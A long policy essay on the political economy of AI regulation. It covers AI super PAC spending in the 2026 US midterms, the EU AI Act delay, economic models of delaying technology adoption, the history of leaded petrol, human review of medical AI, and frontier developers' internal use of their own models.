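Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. But Anthropic was still asking for more regulation than existing federal law, which gives nobody a general power to block a dangerous model. Carpenter and Moss's first step is meant to settle which comparison matters, but here even people who share a fear of catastrophe disagree about that.

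The details of these clauses matter more than their general direction. Court review protects a developer from an official who blocks a product for political reasons, but a judge may want proof of imminent danger that nobody can supply until it is too late. Unlicensed evaluators would be cheaper and could start work sooner, but those who depend on developers for business have reason to please them, as credit-rating agencies did when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage bonds before 2008. The clauses could lead to capture only if they became law. If Congress adopted them largely as Anthropic wrote them, the company's role would be much easier to establish than in most disputes over capture, because the draft is public.

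### Europe puts back its deadline

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

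In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. They got 12 to 16 months. Digital rights campaigners called the amendment a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed.

The European Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards were unfinished, so companies would have had to obey the law before anyone had told them in detail how. This was true, and it would have justified some delay even if no company had written a letter. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, which would be odd in a law written for the industry. Another postponement would be a better test of the industry's influence if the standards are ready by late 2027, because the Commission could no longer give the same reason.

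The delay mainly helps banks, recruiters and manufacturers that put AI into their products, rather than frontier AI companies. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

### Two networks with opposite aims

In 2026 the argument over AI rules moved into American elections, chiefly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. According to Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the first large AI super PAC was Leading the Future, which announced itself in August 2025 with $100 million and promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". It followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewarded friendly candidates from both parties and spent heavily against hostile ones.

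A second network, Public First, set out to counter it. The two wanted different things from Congress, so it is misleading to add their money together as "AI spending" and ask what the industry bought. The table follows *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), which also covers a third group.

| Network | Main sources of money | What it wants | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
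| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Everyone they opposed lost |

Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic did not allow its gifts to be used for elections. The restriction limits less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for policy education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

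Olson's theory fits these networks well. A few donors each had enough at stake to pay without waiting for others, so neither network needed a mass membership. But Olson and Stigler both tend to treat an industry as having one interest. Here, by Gage's figures, the safety side and the union-backed groups together spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats.

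### The race for New York's 12th district

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First and its allies spent far more to support him, though accounts differ on how much. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all groups supporting him at $19 million.

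Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote and without a large sum from any AI company. Leading the Future had beaten Bores, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. In a news report that the campaign group Encode reposted, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom OpenAI was about to hire, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher also favours a moratorium on data centres.

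The attack may still have had some value to its backers as a warning. A legislator in another state who is thinking of writing an AI safety bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but also that it could bring even more spending in support. Bores's loss also doesn't show what effect the money had, because both sides spent so much at once and there is no similar race without that spending to compare it with.

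### A bad November for Leading the Future

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of the direct spending that Sledge tracked had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

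The network's largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in Gage's tally of official filings to $4.8 million in press reports. Two House candidates backed by Leading the Future, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

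Three defeats are not much evidence. If each race had been even, the network would have had a one-in-eight chance of losing all three, and its candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Gage says they flipped more than 40 House seats.

The wave makes the other side's record look better too. Public First supported winning Democrats in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, where they included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. It also supported Republicans who shared its concerns, and most of them lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed eleven defeated targets between them, but both counted Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten people, nearly all Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate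 from that of the wave.

### Why a 90 per cent win rate can mean nothing

Super PACs like to announce how many of their candidates won, but they can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would probably have won anyway. Suppose a network gives money to 20 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning without it, and to 3 who have an even chance. Even if the money has no effect, the network can expect about 20.5 of the 23 to win, or 89 per cent. If it loses all three close races and one of the others, it can still advertise a win rate of 83 per cent. Its money can add at most 5 points to the chances of a candidate who already has a 95 per cent chance.

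Fairshake, for example, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted separately and found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losers. Small gifts to near-certain winners are also meant to reward or buy loyalty, as White noted in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The $250 million in that title combines money from both industries, and most of it came from crypto, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race.

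Counting winners also leaves out how much each race cost. By July, 10 of Public First's 11 candidates had won, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted. The exception was Bores, and the group had probably spent more on him so far than on all the others combined.

Campaign spending in a safe seat can still matter, because the real contest may be the primary. White's *Election results* calls a race "competitive" if forecasters rated the general election a toss-up or leaning to one side, so the label can miss a close primary. When Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to Republican primary candidates in Georgia, Iowa and Montana, Fox News described all three districts as reliably Republican. Even the ratings can be wrong, since Flint, the Montana candidate, won the primary but lost the seat in November.

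### What the industry and its critics made of the result

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive, runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group that large technology companies helped to fund. He told reporters not to "confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" and pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres had won more often than those who supported them. Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, agreed that Trump and the cost of living mattered but thought voters had also made their views on AI clear.

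Kovacevich's comparison has the same flaw as a win rate. A candidate in a safe state can oppose a popular ban with little risk, so the winners may have opposed bans because they were already likely to win.

The critics' favourite number is also weak evidence. When Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) appeared, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost had records that favoured AI. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Newsweek's average score for the party is well on the side of its scale that favours data centres, so large Republican losses were bound to include many supporters of AI. A fair test would compare the AI supporters who lost with sceptical Republicans in equally close districts.

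In one survey, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results, because more people named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The center campaigns for AI safety, so it had an incentive to claim a larger effect.

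The clearest evidence comes from ballots that asked about data centres directly. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes show hostility to building data centres, at least where the question reached a ballot. They are weaker evidence of views on frontier AI laws, because a voter who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no view on how quickly an AI developer should report an incident.

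The industry's money could still affect policy even if it doesn't win close races. After Fairshake spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. White thinks much of a super PAC's power comes from legislators' fear of it, and expects crypto's defeats to reduce that fear. Leading the Future has said it will return in 2028.

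The candidates the network supported in safe seats will vote on any new attempt to override state laws. Because the network chose candidates who already agreed with it, their supporting preemption more often than colleagues who received nothing will not prove that the money changed their minds. A member who opposed preemption in 2025 and switched after receiving the network's support would be better evidence.

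## What each response does to safety

Most groups that slow AI down are protecting income, but a delay can make people safer whatever the motive. Whether it does depends mainly on what people learn during the delay.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 a year for 20 years, with a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, the people who adopt it will suffer an irreversible loss of 1,000. Adopting it now is worth 100, which is 200 in benefits less an expected loss of 100. If people wait two years and learn whether it is dangerous, they give up 20 in benefits but avoid the loss, and they have a 90 per cent chance of 18 good years, worth 162. If they wait two years and learn nothing, they get 180 less the same expected loss, or 80.

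In this example, the two-year wait is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a danger that exists. But if the chance of danger were below about 2.4 per cent, adopting at once would be better even if waiting revealed everything. Adopting at once is also better if people can easily undo the harm. If they could spot the danger immediately and withdraw the technology after losing only 100, adopting now would be worth 170.

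Permanently banning the technology has zero value, which is worse than adopting it without first learning whether it is dangerous. A ban would be better than such adoption only if the chance of danger were above 20 per cent, and even then waiting to learn more would be better.

A company that doesn't have to pay for all the harm reaches a different answer. If it collected the whole benefit of 200 but bore only 100 of the 1,000 in harm, adopting now would be worth 190 to it. It would adopt even if it were certain of the danger, because the benefit would still exceed its share of the harm. An incumbent that hurries a technology along may therefore be acting rationally while everyone else carries most of the risk.

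### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when society should delay adopting a new technology. A planner decides, industry by industry, whether to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, and each year without one makes the planner slightly more confident that none will come.

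After a disaster, every industry still using the new technology suffers damage each year. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because better capabilities do more harm in the wrong hands. The planner would like to switch every industry back, but some cannot return. If the two technologies suit every industry equally well, the planner adopts the new one in a given industry when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

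Q_N and Q_O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The chance that a disaster is coming at all is μ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive is λ, and the chance that an industry could not switch back is η. The interest rate is ρ, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is what the industry gains this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster traps the industry this year, multiplied by everything the industry would lose from then on.

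Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and trap half the industries. Damage ranges from one to five times output. The interest rate is 4 per cent, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 5 per cent, and the new technology produces 20 per cent more than the old. With the old technology's output set at 1, an industry where damage would be twice output gains 0.20 a year by adopting the new technology and faces an expected loss of 0.18, so it adopts, while one where damage would be three times output waits because its expected loss is 0.29.

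With these numbers, no industry adopts for about the first 18 years, and all have adopted after about 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, the first industries adopt after about nine years, but the last wait almost 60. A faster-improving technology would do more damage by the time a disaster struck, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. This result holds only if the damage would exceed output. If it would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

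In the model, private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that fills social media with disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the new technology would slow adoption in every industry without changing the order. A "regulatory sandbox" could change the order by letting the industries with the least potential for harm choose freely while the others wait until a set date.

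### What use can teach and waiting cannot

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their results. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI, because the parameters are guesses. The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) replaced that assumption with learning by doing, in which regulators discover harms from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because regulators find the harms sooner and can react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess before release. If the danger in the first example were of this kind, waiting two years would reveal nothing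 and would be worth only 80.

A limited trial can be better than either choice. If a tenth of the users adopt the technology for two years, and both the benefit and the loss shrink to a tenth, the trial causes an expected 10 in damage, yields 2 in benefits and reveals the danger. The whole plan is then worth 154, nearly as much as learning of the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to later work.

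A limited trial works only if harm grows in proportion to use. A hospital that tries diagnostic AI on a tenth of its patients exposes only that tenth to the AI's mistakes. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, restricting it to a tenth of its users doesn't remove nine-tenths of the danger, because one user is enough. Laboratory tests before release are therefore more useful for dangers of that kind, and supervised use for ordinary errors.

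The old technology is also safe in the model, but often not in reality. In DuPont's case the old technology was CFCs, and the sooner customers switched to substitutes, the less ozone CFCs destroyed. When doctors miss cancers that AI would have found, delaying the AI harms patients. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption may be right if regulators can prevent misuse directly.

### Barriers in the wrong places

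Like a regulatory sandbox, barriers that incumbents obtain limit where a technology can be used, but those limits depend on the incumbents' incomes rather than the technology's dangers. In Fooken and colleagues' model, for example, the more paid reports AI replaces, the sooner providers turn against it, regardless of how much a particular patient would benefit.

| | An organised group would lose income | No organised group would lose much income |
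|---|---|---|
| Low danger | AI that renews a routine prescription; margarine | AI that corrects spelling |
| High danger | AI that diagnoses emergency patients without supervision | AI that helps someone make a biological weapon; highly capable AI used inside the company that built it |

In the middle column, incumbents press for barriers. In the top row this mostly wastes time, since the two-year delay to a safe technology in the first example costs 20 and prevents no harm. Congress passed the American margarine taxes, for example, when nobody had shown that margarine was more dangerous than butter. (Some later margarines contained trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, but the dairy farmers were not campaigning against those.) A government or a public campaign has to oppose the dangers in the right-hand column, because no trade will do so to protect itself.

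Incumbents' interests partly match the public's interest in safety. Doctors who defend their role in diagnosing urgent cases may also protect patients, since medical errors can kill. Other incumbents lose money when a technology causes harm. Banks that must refund defrauded customers, for example, have good reason to oppose voice-cloning software. But this overlap is partly luck, and it is weakest where victims are scattered or the harm takes decades to appear.

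### Leaded petrol

When the companies that own a technology also control the research into its dangers, the public may learn very little by waiting. This is the main risk of co-option, and leaded petrol is one of the worst examples.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Alcohol also reduced knocking, but drivers needed much more of it, and no company could patent alcohol itself. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell the lead additive. When Midwestern farm groups promoted petrol blended with alcohol in the 1930s, the oil industry campaigned against them.

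Doctors already knew lead was a poison. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals, under an agreement that let the companies approve the results before publication. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and within days the Bureau published its reassuring findings.

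Ethyl suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An expert committee then spent about seven months studying 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban but asked the government to keep investigating as use grew. Sales resumed in 1926.

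This delay resembled the third case in the first example, in which people wait and learn almost nothing. A short study of adult men could detect severe poisoning, but not a small loss of intelligence in children who breathed the fumes for years. The government did not carry out the long investigation the committee had wanted. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on industry money. He argued that the body naturally takes in and excretes lead, and that ordinary exposure was harmless.

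In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. He lost research funding from the oil industry and the Public Health Service. Leaded petrol began to disappear in the 1970s, partly because car makers were fitting catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins the converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead additive maker Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel. Ethyl sued to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from reducing lead in petrol, and lost on appeal in 1976.

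The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after the first sale. Algeria, the last country where motorists could buy it, stopped selling it in 2021.

British scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica without DuPont's money or permission, and the company accepted limits on CFCs about a year later. Patterson's independent measurements came about 40 years after leaded petrol first went on sale. The comparison suggests that ownership by an incumbent is most dangerous when outsiders cannot measure the harm, or when few of them have the money to try.

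### Whether a reviewer catches AI's mistakes

Professions often accept AI on condition that a licensed person reviews its work. That protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong.

The largest trial of AI in breast screening had encouraging results for radiologists working with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

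Interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed only to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher, and the results were consistent with anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms.

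Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites the trial's earlier reports that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If those figures held elsewhere, a country that screens a million women a year and waited two more years to use AI would find about 2,800 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

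MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with AI for many scans. It does not test whether the remaining radiologist catches the AI's mistakes, because no group relied on AI alone and nobody deliberately gave the radiologists wrong advice.

Experiments that did so are less encouraging. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists classified only about 20 per cent correctly when it was wrong. Sánchez also describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained to use AI.

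Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial that tested doctors on written cases, those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask, so the trial does not show that the model would do better than doctors in a clinic.

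Review can also weaken the skill it depends on. In one study, doctors who had used AI routinely in colonoscopies found growths called adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients when working without it, compared with 28.4 per cent before they started using it. Sánchez treats this as a sign of a problem, not proof, because the study compared the same clinics at two times. He alone selected the studies for his review, so he may have missed some with contrary findings.

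Review becomes less useful as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI makes 10 errors in 100 cases, review removes 5 and adds 0.9, leaving 5.9. If it makes 2, review removes 1 and adds 0.98, leaving 1.98, which is almost no benefit. Reviewers who see fewer errors may also check less carefully. Hospitals could measure both rates by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' work, and regulators could drop the review requirement where reviewers add as many mistakes as they remove.

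### AI used inside the companies that build it

Medical boards and bar associations decide what AI may do for patients and clients, but they have no say over what a developer's own staff do with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, a practice it calls internal deployment.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why developers' internal use of AI models may carry more risk than a public product. Developers sometimes let their researchers use versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An internal system may also be able to edit the company's code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot. Laws in California and New York address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defined how extensive the use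 must be before the main duties apply. A federal bill they examined could be enforced only once a developer released a model.

When AI is used outside the company that developed it, that use also produces evidence, because customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists investigate. Outsiders can see very little of the evidence from internal use. A barrier that keeps AI out of clinics therefore reduces what the public can learn from its use, but doesn't stop the developer from continuing its own work.

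That work is speeding up at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation and found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but it did not think AI could yet do the most important parts of model training by itself.

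*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help. The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work.

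Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This partly resembles the agreement between General Motors and the Bureau of Mines. But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access to models. It was also free to publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

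METR also used that freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders still cannot check the evidence, and METR saw it only because Anthropic invited it in.

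### Whether lost revenue would slow development

Barriers to outside use could still slow a developer by taking away customers. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue pays for more computing power, which helps build better models. If doctors, lawyers and unions kept AI out of enough workplaces, developers would have less to spend on the next model.

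The effect is probably small for any one profession. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he counted grew 4.7 times in 2025. At that rate, a company that lost 10 per cent of its revenue to a new barrier would take about three and a half weeks to regain its old level. A company that lost half would take a little over five months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the recoveries would take about eight weeks and one year.

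Investors pay for much of the computing power, and they care about revenue many years ahead. A ban on AI in medicine might cost a developer little this year, but investors might stop funding new data centres if they took it as a sign that other professions would win similar bans. Widespread barriers could therefore slow development much more than the initial loss of revenue would suggest.

In the short run, losing customers might even speed up a developer's research. A developer that has already paid for data centres would have spare computers to use for it. Debt would give the company a reason to find other customers, but if it expects its next model to be far more valuable, it may prefer to use the spare capacity to build that model. METR's finding about computing power also suggests that money for larger training runs is only part of what sets the pace, although AI that assists researchers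 needs computers too.

Slowing development through lost sales also deprives everyone else of benefits, because halving developers' revenue would require governments to keep AI out of a great many useful jobs, most of them harmless. A direct limit on training would sacrifice fewer of those benefits, but a profession whose licensing rules already keep AI out has little reason to lobby for one.
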